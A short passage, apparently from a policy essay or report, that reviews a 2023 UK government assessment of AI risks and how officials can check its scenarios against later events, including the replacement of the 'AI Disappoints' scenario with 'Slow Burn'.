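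A check of a past assessment should also cover what the assessment left out. The 2023 paper excluded military uses of AI, so there are no forecasts about conflict between states to check. It mentions risks from unpredictable AI systems in a single phrase. The incidents of 2026 suggest that the subject deserved its own entry, although they happened after the forecast period.

Scenarios have no probabilities to score, but officials can check whether events have moved outside the scenarios' range. At the low end of the 2023 set, AI in 2030 would still be limited to "call and response", answering requests under human supervision. Agents had gone beyond that by 2026, so the Government Office for Science replaced that scenario, "AI Disappoints", with "Slow Burn", in which AI improves substantially even though progress slows. A department that tested a policy against the old scenario should test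 it again.
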